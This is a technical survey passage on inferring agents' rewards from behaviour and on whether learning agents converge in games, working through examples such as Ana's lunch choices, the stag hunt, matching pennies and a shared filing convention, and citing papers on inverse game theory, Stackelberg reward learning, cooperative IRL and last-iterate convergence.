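Let $\delta_1$ be how much more Ana values the canteen than the park when Ben is in the canteen, and $\delta_2$ the same difference when he is in the park. The true values are 1 and −1. If Ben goes to the canteen with probability $p$, Ana's choices reveal only an average of the two:

$$p\,\delta_1 + (1-p)\,\delta_2 = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P(\text{canteen})}{P(\text{park})}$$

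Unlimited data from the first period give $0.9\,\delta_1 + 0.1\,\delta_2 = 0.8$, which is one equation in two unknowns. The true values satisfy it, but so does $\delta_1 = \delta_2 = 0.8$, which describes someone who likes the canteen and doesn't care about Ben. (This ambiguity is separate from potential shaping, since lunch has no later consequences here.)

The second period gives $0.1\,\delta_1 + 0.9\,\delta_2 = -0.8$. Adding the equations gives $\delta_1 + \delta_2 = 0$, and subtracting them gives $\delta_1 - \delta_2 = 2$, so $\delta_1 = 1$ and $\delta_2 = -1$. When the observer analyzes the two periods separately, the change in Ben's habits that spoiled the pooled estimate is enough to identify Ana's preferences.

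Ben's probabilities have to differ a good deal between the two periods. If they are $p$ and $q$, the observer finds $\delta_1 - \delta_2$ by dividing the difference between the two right-hand sides by $p - q$. An error of 0.1 in that difference becomes an error of 0.125 in the result if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, but an error of 1 if they are 0.9 and 0.8.

The observer also needs to know what Ana was responding to. Suppose the log records where both of them ate each day, and the observer pools the two periods but assumes that Ana could see where Ben was before she chose. She was in the canteen on 77% of the days when he was, so the observer estimates $\delta_1$ as 0.59 instead of 1. The estimate has the right sign, but the observer has mistaken Ana's uncertainty about where Ben would be for a weak preference.

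Even an accurate record of Ben's habits can mislead if something else changed at the same time. Perhaps the first period was winter and the second was summer, and Ana likes to eat somewhere warm. She could make exactly the same choices, and the two equations would still imply that she is fond of Ben. If Ben instead tossed a coin each month to choose which habit to follow, and told Ana the result, the seasons would balance out between his habits, and only the habits could explain a lasting difference in her choices. Randomized variation is therefore better evidence than variation that an observer merely records.

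### What a single equilibrium leaves open

*Inverse game theory* infers the payoffs of several agents from how they play. Much of this work assumes that the observed play is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per agent, where no agent can gain by changing only its own. The observer can then treat each policy as a best response to the others.

Assuming that the agents are in equilibrium reveals little about their payoffs by itself. As Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, any behaviour is an equilibrium in a game where every payoff is zero. They therefore search within a given family of payoff functions with unknown parameters. Their method uses two opposing optimisers. One looks for changes of policy that would have given the agents higher payoffs under the chosen parameters, while the other tries to choose parameters under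 which no such changes exist. This takes polynomial time for a large class of games, and on Spanish electricity markets the approach predicted prices better than ARIMA, a standard time-series method. But good price forecasts do not show that the inferred payoffs are right, because different payoffs can support the same equilibrium.

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward function under which the observed policies would be an equilibrium. In their running example, the stag hunt, two hunters get 3 each if both hunt stag, 1 each if both hunt hare, and nothing if they choose differently. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria.

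An observer who sees only the first equilibrium can infer that neither hunter would gain by switching to hare alone, but nothing else about the rewards. One feasible reward function pays each hunter 2 for hunting stag together, 0 for choosing differently and −1 for hunting hare together. It fits the data but makes stag the better choice whatever the other hunter does. An observer who adopted it would expect a hunter to stay with stag after their partner had switched to hare, when the real hunter would switch too. Freihaut and Ramponi consider requiring the reward function to fit every equilibrium of the true game, but an observer rarely sees them all, and even computing one is intractable in general.

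Noise in the agents' choices narrows the set. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each agent follows the Boltzmann rule given the others' policies. The observer can then infer how much worse an option is from how often a hunter picks it, as with Ana's choices. If the observer knows that the two hunters have the same payoffs but different, known sharpness, their policies give two equations, which determine the advantage of stag when the partner hunts stag (3) and the advantage of hare when the partner hunts hare (1). This rules out the misleading reward function above, although the four payoffs remain unknown.

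Freihaut and Ramponi also rely on noise to give the game a single equilibrium. This works in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but not always in the stag hunt. With $\beta = 5$ for both hunters, the stag hunt has one equilibrium in which they almost always hunt stag and another in which they hunt hare about 99% of the time. An observer who knew the payoffs exactly would still have to guess which equilibrium a new pair would settle into.

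The shortage of equations gets worse with more actions, because rewards depend on combinations of actions while each policy covers only one agent's actions. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. Freihaut and Ramponi prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant in zero-sum games where it splits into a part for each player's action, $R(s,a,b) = R(s,a) + R(s,b)$. But this condition removes the interaction that caused the difficulty. In Ana's case, it would mean $\delta_1 = \delta_2$, so Ben's location would not affect which place she preferred.

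*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the interaction but limits the number of unknowns by studying zero-sum games in which the payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, a quantal response equilibrium gives $m + n - 2$ linear equations for the weights. The weights are identifiable exactly when $d$ of these equations are independent. If each player has ten actions, there are 18 equations, which is too few for 100 separate payoffs but may be enough for a payoff built from a dozen features.

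This calculation requires the observer to know how sharply the players choose. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, show that if the sharpness is unknown, equilibrium data determine only the product of sharpness and reward. Ana with a sharpness of $\beta = 2$ and stakes of 1 behaves exactly like someone with $\beta = 1$ and stakes of 2. Virk and colleagues resolve this by fixing the overall size of the weights in advance. In their simulations, the method recovered the relative weights accurately even when the assumed size was wrong by a factor of ten. Relative weights are enough to predict what Ana will do as long as her sharpness stays the same, but not to decide whether her wish for company should outweigh someone else's wish for a quiet table.

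Data from a settled equilibrium also limit what an observer can learn. Because nobody's policy is changing, each agent faces the same opponents throughout, and the observer gets only the equivalent of Ana's first period. Agents that are still learning may never reach an equilibrium, but the observer can see how each of them responds to different opponents.

### Learning enough to act well

An observer may not need the whole reward function. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, ask whether the data are enough to choose a good policy against an agent who will respond to it. They study *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower sees it and responds. In their version, the follower responds according to the Boltzmann rule, and the leader knows its own reward function but has to infer the follower's.

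Let $J(\mu)$ be the leader's true expected reward from committing to policy $\mu$, taking the follower's response into account. The leader picks the policy $\hat\mu$ that would be best if its inferred reward function were correct, and its loss is

$$\text{SubOpt}(\hat\mu) = \max_{\mu} J(\mu) - J(\hat\mu)$$

Roughly, the follower's reward is *strategically identifiable* if enough data of the given kind would make this loss arbitrarily small. Errors in the inferred reward don't matter if they leave the leader's best policy unchanged. Ordinary regret compares the leader's policy with alternatives while holding the follower's behaviour fixed, so it misses the main effect of a new policy, which is the follower's response.

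Their first result is that watching the response to one fixed policy is sometimes not enough even for this weaker goal. In the lunch example, suppose Ben is the leader and wants Ana to eat in the canteen, but has so far split his lunches evenly between the canteen and the park. If Ana is seeking him out, he should always go to the canteen, and she will follow with probability 0.88. If she is avoiding him, he should always go to the park, which sends her to the canteen with the same probability. But while he splits his lunches evenly, Ana chooses at random in both cases, so he can't learn which is true, however many lunches he observes.

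Whatever Ben does next, the two possible Anas' probabilities of going to the canteen add up to 1. If he knew which Ana he faced, his best results against the two would add up to 1.76. His two losses therefore add up to 0.76, so at least one of them is 0.38 or more.

Bergerault and colleagues show that the same trap exists for any fixed policy. If Ben had gone to the canteen 90% of the time, a seeker and an avoider of the original kind would look very different. But someone with $\delta_1 = 0.1$ and $\delta_2 = -0.9$ would then be indistinguishable from someone with the signs reversed. For rewards scaled between 0 and 1, they prove that no algorithm that sees only one policy pair can guarantee, with probability above one half, a loss of at most

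$$c_\beta = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

which is about 0.13 at $\beta = 2$. This is a worst-case result. It establishes that some followers are impossible to read from one policy, not that most are.

A leader who varies its policy escapes the trap but still has to gather data. For follower rewards with $d \geq 32$ unknown weights, and $K \geq 4d$ interactions, Bergerault and colleagues construct a game in which every algorithm has an expected loss of at least

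$$\frac{R_{\max}}{44}\sqrt{\frac{d}{K}}$$

for some values of the weights, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward at stake for the leader. The follower in this game has two options, and just one of the leader's $d$ actions makes the option that the leader wants slightly more attractive. The leader has to find out which action it is. Halving the guaranteed loss takes four times as many interactions.

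Their own algorithm achieves this rate in $K$, up to logarithmic factors. It starts by trying a varied set of leader policies fixed in advance. In each later round, the leader estimates the follower's weights from all the responses so far by maximum likelihood, commits to the policy whose response should most reduce its remaining uncertainty, and observes one response. The most informative policies tend to make the follower nearly indifferent between options that differ in the features whose weights are still uncertain.

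The proof's required warm-up grows exponentially with the follower's sharpness $\beta$, because a very sharp follower almost never shows its second choice. With weights of total size at most 1, the factor is $e^{2\beta}$, which is 55 at $\beta = 2$ but about 22,000 at $\beta = 5$. Guo and colleagues found the same obstacle with efficient bandit learners.

Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, built from recorded elephant movements. Rangers lead by choosing probabilities over 23 patrol schedules, and poachers follow by choosing one of 23 sites. A site loses two thirds of its value to the poachers if patrols cover it completely. The algorithm was given the relevant features but not their three weights, and it observed up to 1,600 poacher actions in each of 50 runs.

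It roughly matched or beat every alternative, including some that had the advantage of seeing poachers respond to rangers who were already playing an equilibrium. The best of these came close on the task those rangers were solving. The gap was clearer when the researchers gave the rangers new priorities, such as protecting particular sites, and asked for a new patrol plan without further data. This fits the theory, since a new plan depends on how poachers respond to patrols they have not faced before.

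However, the park is a fairly easy case for a passive observer. It has only three unknown weights, and with 23 sites, one mixed patrol policy can supply up to 22 equations, so the impossibility result need not apply. In this case, active choice mainly reduces the amount of data needed.

Choosing the leader's policies actively matters more in a smaller synthetic game. The leader has many actions, and all but the first give a reward of 0.75 and reveal nothing about the follower. The first action's average reward equals the share of the time the follower picks a certain option, which is 0.88. A leader who thought the follower was indifferent would expect only 0.5 and stay with the safe actions. The active algorithm quickly found the informative action, while the two baselines that chose policies at random fell further behind as the number of actions grew.

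### When the learner is the other agent

In the ranger example, the learner's own changing policy provides the evidence. The same is true of an assistant that works alongside a person, so the change it has to deal with comes from its own policy.

The best-known model of this situation is *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function at the start. This gives the robot a reason to learn what the human wants and the human a reason to teach it. The human's best demonstration may differ from what an expert working alone would do. For example, someone showing a robot around a kitchen might open a cupboard they don't need so that the robot knows it matters.

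Because the two agents share a goal, their influence on each other is helpful in principle. A robot that knows how a person would teach can learn more from each demonstration than one that assumes the person is just doing the task. But in the model, the pair share one fixed reward function, so it doesn't cover cases where the robot's behaviour changes what the person wants, or where the robot's owner wants something different from the person it is watching.

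*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) keeps the shared reward but has the two agents act at the same time. At the start of each episode, the learner commits to a policy, and the human sees it and responds. Because the learner's policy is part of the human's environment, the learner can design the environment in which it observes the human.

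Their test case is a 7×7 maze with locked doors. The human steers a cart towards three prizes worth 1, 2 and 3. The learner doesn't know where the prizes are, but it can unlock two of the doors around the cart at each step, and its choice of doors for each position creates a maze. The human's choices in different mazes, such as turning left in one or taking a long detour in another, give the learner more information about the prizes.

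Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that, for any reward function, there is some environment in which the optimal response identifies the reward up to its scale and an added constant. The result assumes that the human responds perfectly, that the learner sees the human's whole policy, and that the learner can set any transition probabilities. The right environment also depends on the reward function, which the learner doesn't know. The theorem therefore shows how the learner could check a guess about the reward in one episode, but not how it could find the reward that quickly.

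Their practical algorithm keeps the set of reward functions consistent with every past response, picks one at random as its guess, and plays its part in the plan that would be best for both agents if the guess were right. If the plan is bad, the human's response may contradict the guess, and the algorithm then removes that guess and others like it from the set. The learner's average regret falls to zero as long as every guess that leads to a bad plan also predicts a response that the human might not give. Ben splitting his lunches evenly would violate a condition of this kind, because the even split would not rule out either wrong guess about Ana.

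In simulations with the maze and with randomly generated environments, this learner's regret fell within a few episodes to well below the regret of a learner given only the response to its first policy. With noisy humans and partial observations, extra demonstrations in the same environment helped somewhat, but demonstrations in new environments helped much more.

Drivers, pedestrians and negotiators have partly conflicting goals. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) allows any relation between the learner's reward and the other agent's. In its method, an inner loop fits the other agent's reward function to the latest interactions, and an outer loop adjusts the learner's policy to increase the learner's own reward. Each adjustment changes how the other agent behaves, so the learner collects new interactions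 before fitting again.

The table shows the learner's average reward in four simulated environments. The benchmark is a method that knows both true reward functions, so scores closer to the benchmark's are better.

| Environment | Both rewards known | Method of Mao and colleagues | Assumes a shared reward (method of Kleine Büning and colleagues) | Learns from one fixed batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
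| Hiding a target from an adversary | 5.03 | 4.84 | 7.59 | 13.09 |
| StarCraft battle with an ally | 19.01 | 18.87 | 18.94 | 17.56 |
| Robot moving around a person | −20.22 | −21.09 | −54.20 | −101.45 |
| Network security | −16.96 | −17.38 | −21.68 | −20.13 |

Assuming a shared reward barely hurt performance in the StarCraft battle, where the agents did share one, but it more than doubled the robot's losses around a person. The last column gives results for a learner that fits a reward to demonstrations recorded against its initial policy and never collects more. This learner did worst in the robot task, where the robot's final policy was far from the one the person had been responding to.

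High scores in the first row are also errors, because Mao and colleagues computed both sides' policies from the learned reward functions and then scored them with the true ones. A learner that misunderstands its adversary is therefore tested against an adversary that plays badly. Their convergence proof shows only that the outer loop approaches a point where small adjustments no longer help the learner, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds. It does not show that the inferred reward function is the true one.

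These methods also depend on the other agent not trying to mislead the learner. The simulated poachers respond to each patrol policy without trying to influence later ones. Real poachers who realised that the rangers were studying them might avoid their favourite site for a while so that the rangers would leave it unguarded.

Delay is a more ordinary problem. The methods of Bergerault and colleagues and Kleine Büning and colleagues assume that the other agent knows each new policy and responds to it at once. Suppose Ana takes a month to notice that Ben has moved to the park. She still goes to the canteen 83% of the time during that month, but a careful observer has already recorded Ben's new habit. The observer's second equation becomes $0.1\,\delta_1 + 0.9\,\delta_2 = 0.8$, and together with the first it gives $\delta_1 = \delta_2 = 0.8$. The observer concludes that Ana loves the canteen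 and doesn't care about Ben. A learner that updates its policy faster than people can adjust to it would keep collecting misleading evidence like this.

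## Does joint learning converge, and to what?

If the agents around a demonstrator eventually stopped changing, the errors described so far would be temporary. An observer could wait, discard the earlier records and apply a method that assumes an equilibrium. Whether agents who learn from one another stop changing depends on the game and on how they learn. It also depends on what one measures, because average behaviour can settle while the agents' current policies keep changing. Even agents who share a goal can settle on a poor way of pursuing it.

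### Why single-agent proofs fail

In a fixed MDP, a learner has a fixed target, the true value $Q^*$ of each action under the best policy. If it applies the Q-learning update to every estimate at once, using exact averages instead of single outcomes, each round cuts the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the largest error falls by at least 99% within 44 rounds. The convergence proof for ordinary Q-learning, which works from noisy samples, relies on this shrinkage.

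When the other agents are learning too, the target moves. If it moves by up to $d$ each round, the largest error $e_n$ after $n$ rounds satisfies only

$$e_{n+1} \le \gamma\, e_n + d$$

This allows a lasting error of $d/(1-\gamma)$, which is ten times $d$ at $\gamma = 0.9$, so the proof works only if the movement shrinks to zero. But the movement comes from the other agents' learning, and proving that they settle would require this learner to have settled already.

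Convergence proofs for *policy-gradient* learners, which follow the gradient of their expected reward, fail at a different step. With small enough steps, a lone learner keeps increasing a single function that has a maximum, so its gains eventually shrink toward zero. In a game, each agent tries to increase its own function, and every step by one agent changes the gradients the others follow. There may be no single quantity that all their steps increase.

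### Circling the equilibrium

In matching pennies, Mia and Leo each show heads or tails. Mia wins if the coins match, and Leo wins if they don't. Let $x$ be Mia's probability of heads minus one half, and let $y$ be the same for Leo. With suitable units for the stakes, Mia's expected winnings are $xy$ and Leo's are $-xy$. The only Nash equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, where each shows heads with probability one half.

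If both follow their gradients at the same time with step size $\eta$, then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta\, x_t$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

so every step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. At $\eta = 0.1$ they are about 1.64 times further out after 100 steps. If Mia starts at 60% heads and Leo at 50%, their distance grows from 0.1 to 0.164. They circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, with Mia chasing Leo's habit and Leo running from hers, until they reach the limits of what a probability can be.

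Smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't stop the circling. At $\eta = 0.01$, the same number of turns takes about 1,000 steps and increases the distance by 5%. As the step size approaches zero, the path approaches a closed circle.

The *average* of their policies stays much closer to the equilibrium than the policies themselves. Over those first 100 steps at $\eta = 0.1$, it is only 0.026 away, because the two halves of each circle nearly cancel. As with Ana's lunches, pooling the record would hide that each of them is nearly always leaning one way or the other.

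The *extra-gradient* method removes the problem in this game with a small change to the learning rule. Both players take a trial step, compute the gradients at the point they reach, then go back and take the real step with those gradients. Each real step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1-\eta^2+\eta^4}$, so after 100 steps at $\eta = 0.1$ the distance is 0.61 of its starting value. *Optimistic* methods get a similar effect by extrapolating from the last two gradients. *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games* (2024) lists several versions of both that converge in fixed zero-sum games.

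But these methods are equally good only while the game stays fixed. *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games* (2023) proves that when the payoffs vary periodically, extra-gradient still converges to a Nash equilibrium while the optimistic method diverges.

### What learning rules cannot guarantee

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) showed in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that, within a broad class of learning rules, no uncoupled rule reaches equilibrium in every game. A rule is *uncoupled* if a player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and on the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. An independent learner's rule is uncoupled by design.

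Their theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that depend only on the current state of play. It considers families of games that each have exactly one Nash equilibrium, and a rule succeeds only if play returns to the equilibrium exponentially fast after any small displacement. They give examples of games for which no uncoupled rule succeeds on every game in even an arbitrarily small neighbourhood. They do not assume that players try to improve their payoffs, so the obstacle is that a player's rule cannot use the other players' payoffs.

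One example has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In equilibrium, each player picks each action 50% of the time. If player 3's reward for one kind of mismatch rises from 1 to 1.1, player 1 picks one action 52% of the time in the new equilibrium, while the others stay at 50%. A learning rule that converges to equilibrium must leave these probabilities unchanged in the new game. But player 1's adjustment cannot depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay at 52% when the players are at that point in the original game.

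Player 1 therefore has no tendency to correct its own small deviation from 50%, and the same argument applies to the other two players. In a stable system, these tendencies must add up to a positive number. Here they add up to zero, so some small deviations grow.

An assistant that infers someone's reward from their behaviour still counts as uncoupled, since it sees what the person does but not their payoffs. But it has a memory, and the theorem covers only rules without one. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can almost surely reach a *pure* equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, whenever one exists. They find it by searching, and the search is not guaranteed to be quick.

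Policy gradients can fail even in games with a simple structure. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, study several agents who jointly steer one system. The next state is a linear function of the current state and everyone's inputs, and each agent minimizes its own quadratic objective. With only one agent, policy gradients converge to the optimum.

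The researchers prove that, with several agents, all the gradients vanish together only at a Nash equilibrium, provided the starting states vary enough, so learning could stop only there. But an equilibrium can be a *saddle point*, which attracts the agents from some directions and repels them in others. If the agents start at random points near such an equilibrium and take small steps, they fail to converge to it with probability 1. In one of the researchers' games, with a step size of 0.05, each step more than halves the agents' displacement from the equilibrium in one direction but increases it by about 1% in another, where it doubles in 66 steps.

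Mazumdar and colleagues sampled 1,000 two-agent games at each of many parameter settings to estimate how common this is. The share with a saddle-point equilibrium ranged from 0% to 25% across settings, though these percentages depend on how they drew the games. Zero-sum games of this type cannot have such an equilibrium. In two of the games with a saddle-point equilibrium, agents that started close to it moved away and ended up in a repeating cycle. Unlike in matching pennies, the time average of their policies also missed the equilibrium.

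In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) study continuous, deterministic rules without memory, including rules that use everyone's payoffs and so are not uncoupled. They call a state *chain recurrent* if players who follow the rule can return to it with the help of occasional nudges, however small the nudges have to be. States on a cycle are chain recurrent, as are states where play stops. They prove that there is a game for which no such rule makes the chain recurrent states exactly the Nash equilibria.

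The game has two players with three actions each, and its equilibria form a closed loop in a four-dimensional space of strategies. Because the loop has a hole and the full space does not, no continuous rule can carry every starting point onto the loop in the required way, so some starting points never converge to it.

Later work greatly narrows what this theorem implies. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the proof depends on a *degenerate* game and on the strictest of several definitions of convergence. A game is degenerate when exact numerical coincidences in its payoffs create ties that almost any small change would break. The strictest definition requires, roughly, that some quantity fall along every path until play reaches an equilibrium, and that it have the same value at all equilibria that are connected to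 one another.

If every starting point only has to lead to some equilibrium, every game has a successful rule, which is to pick one equilibrium and move straight towards it. Milionis and colleagues had already shown that a version of this rule meets even their own definition in every nondegenerate game. They also extended the impossibility to approximate equilibria, for a set of games that is not negligibly small. But that result again excludes only rules whose chain recurrent states are exactly the approximate equilibria, so players could still reach one of them.

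Moving straight towards an equilibrium is a poor model of learning, because the players have to find the equilibrium before they take the first step. Finding one is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, and computer scientists believe that not all PPAD problems can be solved efficiently. Biggar and colleagues therefore conjecture that the real barrier is computational, and that a learning rule whose steps are efficient to compute can converge to equilibrium in every game only if every PPAD problem has an efficient algorithm.

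They support the conjecture for two specific families of rules, and they show that a rule with an efficiently computable measure of progress would have implausible consequences for complexity theory. The general conjecture remains open. The difficulty of finding an equilibrium does not directly rule out a rule with easy steps, because the rule might need exponentially many of them. Biggar and colleagues also show that a common style of proof, which queries the rule as a black box, is unlikely to succeed.

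These results all describe the worst case. Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) study typical games in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*. They consider a simple uncoupled rule in which each player, in each period, randomly either switches to a best response or keeps its current action. If the number of players is large relative to the number of actions, this rule almost surely reaches a pure equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of the games without ties that have one. That fraction shrinks exponentially as players are added.

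This is encouraging for large groups, but it applies less to one person and one assistant with many options each. When the number of players is fixed and the number of actions grows, it is no longer true that nearly every game has the property behind the result. The result also doesn't establish how long convergence takes, and interactions between real people may look nothing like a randomly drawn game.

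### When only the average settles

No-regret learning offers a guarantee in every single-round game, but only for a weaker type of equilibrium. In this type, called a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a hypothetical mediator draws one action per agent from a known joint distribution, and no agent would gain by ignoring the mediator and committing in advance to one fixed action. Every Nash equilibrium qualifies, but so do many distributions in which the agents' actions are correlated.

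The link to regret is almost immediate. Treat the agents' shared history as the distribution, with each past round equally likely. What an agent would gain by committing to action $a$ is then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[R^i(a,\, a_t^{-i}) - R^i(a_t^i,\, a_t^{-i})\right]$$

which is exactly its average regret for not having played $a$. If everyone's average regret falls to zero, the history approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

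Suppose a person and an assistant file documents together. If both file by project, the day is worth 10 to each of them. If both file by date, it is worth 6, and if they use different systems, neither can find anything and it is worth 0. If they file by project on even days and by date on odd days, they average 8. Either of them would have averaged only 5 by always filing by project while the other alternated, so neither has any regret, and the alternation is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

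The person and the assistant each file by project half the time. If they chose independently at those rates, they would average only 4, and either could do better by always filing by project. Their separate averages are therefore not a Nash equilibrium, even though the joint history is a coarse correlated equilibrium. A record of only the person's choices would omit the coordination that made those choices sensible.

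Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, because the two players' separate averages do approach a Nash equilibrium. But the policies themselves may not converge. Milionis and colleagues cite results in which learners have good guarantees for their averages while their actual play is periodic, divergent or chaotic.

Markov games make even average convergence harder. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) explain in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* that when an agent deviates, it also changes which states it visits later. How often it would have visited them depends on what the other agents were doing at the time, so the comparison used to calculate regret keeps changing in ways the agent cannot observe.

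They give what is apparently the first algorithm for independent learners that reaches a coarse correlated equilibrium in less than exponential time in discounted Markov games of any structure. In games with a fixed number of steps $H$, when learners get full feedback on the value of every action, the error after $T$ episodes shrinks as $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$. Halving the error takes about 2.5 times as many episodes when $H = 1$, but about 1,300 times as many when $H = 10$. They also prove, under a standard conjecture about the hardness of PPAD, that no polynomial-time method can find such equilibria in discounted games to high accuracy if the answer must be a mixture of a manageable number of policies, as a learning history is.

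### When the current policies settle

An assistant deals with the policy a person has now, not the average of every policy they have tried. *Last-iterate convergence* means that the current policies approach an equilibrium. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025) stresses that guarantees for learning dynamics generally concern the average policies. It also describes a leading optimistic algorithm whose current policies converge in zero-sum games, but at a speed that depends on the payoffs, with no single rate that holds across all such games.

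*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) gives the newest result for these games, and it is much stronger. Two players learn from one continuous stream of experience. Each sees the current state, its own actions and its own payoffs, but never the other's actions or policy. Zhang measures their distance from equilibrium as the sum of what each could gain by changing only its own policy. With high probability, this gap shrinks roughly as $t^{-1/4}$ in every round $t$, so halving it means multiplying the number of rounds by 16. Under the best earlier guarantee of this kind, halving it meant multiplying the number of rounds by more than 500.

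Zhang's algorithm addresses the moving-target problem. Each player estimates future rewards with a fast-moving average, but uses those estimates to change its learning target only by small, capped amounts, and only after new data has arrived from every state. Between changes, each player faces a nearly fixed problem in every state. A penalty on extreme policies keeps players from overreacting to noise, and this penalty weakens as the estimates improve.

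The proof requires both players to run this algorithm and assumes that play keeps returning to every state within a bounded expected time, whatever policies they use. The constants in the bound can also be huge. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by about 180, and offsetting that increase would take about a billion times as many rounds. This is an upper bound, so actual learning may be much faster.

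People do not run Zhang's algorithm, but part of the result still applies when the learner's opponent is a person. If the opponent's policy converges for any reason, the learner's policy approaches a best response to it. The word "independent" also needs caution. *The Harder Path* (2026), which studies zero-sum games with a single round of choices, notes that two players who cannot communicate could still pass each other information by deliberately choosing odd policies. A guarantee for a pair of matched algorithms may therefore depend on cooperation that a person would not recognise.

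Convergence is easier to prove when the agents' interests align in a way that makes the game a *Markov potential game*. Such a game has a single function of everyone's policies, called the potential. When one agent changes its policy, the potential changes by the same amount as that agent's expected reward. Each agent that follows its own gradient therefore also climbs the potential, so the single-agent argument applies again. The simplest case is a game where all agents receive the same reward, and the potential is the expected value of that reward.

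Some games with rivalry, including many routing games, also have a potential. In the commute example, the highway takes $10 + 20x$ minutes and the back road takes 25. If drivers gradually switch to the faster road, three quarters of them end up on the highway, and both routes then take 25 minutes. If they all switched at once, they would all take the highway one day and the back road the next, which is why many of these proofs require small steps.

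*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that independent policy-gradient learners converge to Nash policies in Markov potential games, in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the accuracy required. The paper also shows that one cannot recognise these games by looking at each state separately, because some have states where the agents' immediate interests are opposed, and a game that has a potential in every state may lack one overall.

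Convergence can be slow, and other work speeds it up with the *natural* policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how much it changes the agent's behaviour. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that the current policies converge if the steps are small enough. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) show in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* that the number of iterations needed to get within $\epsilon$ of equilibrium eventually grows only as $1/\epsilon$, down from the previous best of $1/\epsilon^2$. They assume that each agent can evaluate its current policy exactly.

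### Settling on the worse convention

These theorems guarantee a Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. In the filing example, filing by project and filing by date are both equilibria, because anyone who switches alone makes a useful day worthless.

Suppose the person believes that the assistant will file by project with probability $p$. Filing by project is then worth $10p$ on average and filing by date $6(1-p)$, so filing by project is better only if

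$$10p > 6(1-p), \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 0.375$$

If the person and the assistant both start with $p$ below 0.375, both file by date on the first day. Each sees the other do so and lowers $p$ further. They settle on the convention worth 6, although they share the same goal and both know the other convention is worth 10.

Gradient learners have the same threshold. If they file by project with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their expected reward is $10pq + 6(1-p)(1-q)$. Its slope with respect to $p$ is $16q - 6$, which is negative whenever $q$ is below 0.375. If both probabilities start below the threshold, both fall to zero.

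How often this happens depends on the pair's initial beliefs. If these are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, both fall below the threshold 14% of the time and both exceed it 39% of the time. In the remaining cases the two begin with different systems, and they usually settle on the one initially used by whoever takes longer to change their mind.

The usual checks would not reveal the loss. The policies have stopped changing, and neither agent has any regret, since being the only one to file by project would have earned it nothing. An observer who fitted a Boltzmann model only to the person's choices would conclude that the person prefers filing by date. If the assistant made the same inference, it would have a further reason to keep filing by date.

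Occasional experiments may not be enough to escape. If the assistant files by project on a random tenth of days, the person's estimate of $p$ stays near 0.1, so they have no reason to switch, and each experiment lowers the payoff by 6 with no benefit.

The assistant can get the person to switch through sustained effort. Suppose the person judges by the last 20 days and the assistant files by project for eight days in a row. The person's estimate reaches 0.4, and they switch. The pair loses 48 over those eight days and then gains 4 a day, so it recovers the loss after 12 more days. But the assistant would have to know that filing by project is better, expect the person to follow, and accept a short-term loss. An assistant that makes only changes with an immediate benefit would never try it. And if the assistant is wrong about which system suits the person, it will have pushed them into a worse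 one.

### A person and a machine that adapt to each other

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human Machine Co-Adaptation Model and Its Convergence Analysis*, analyse this situation for robot-assisted rehabilitation. A patient and a robot share one reward. Some parts of the state respond only to the patient, some only to the robot, and some to both. The two take turns finding their best policy while the other's stays fixed. In the researchers' earlier simulations, the pair was more likely to oscillate if both updated at once.

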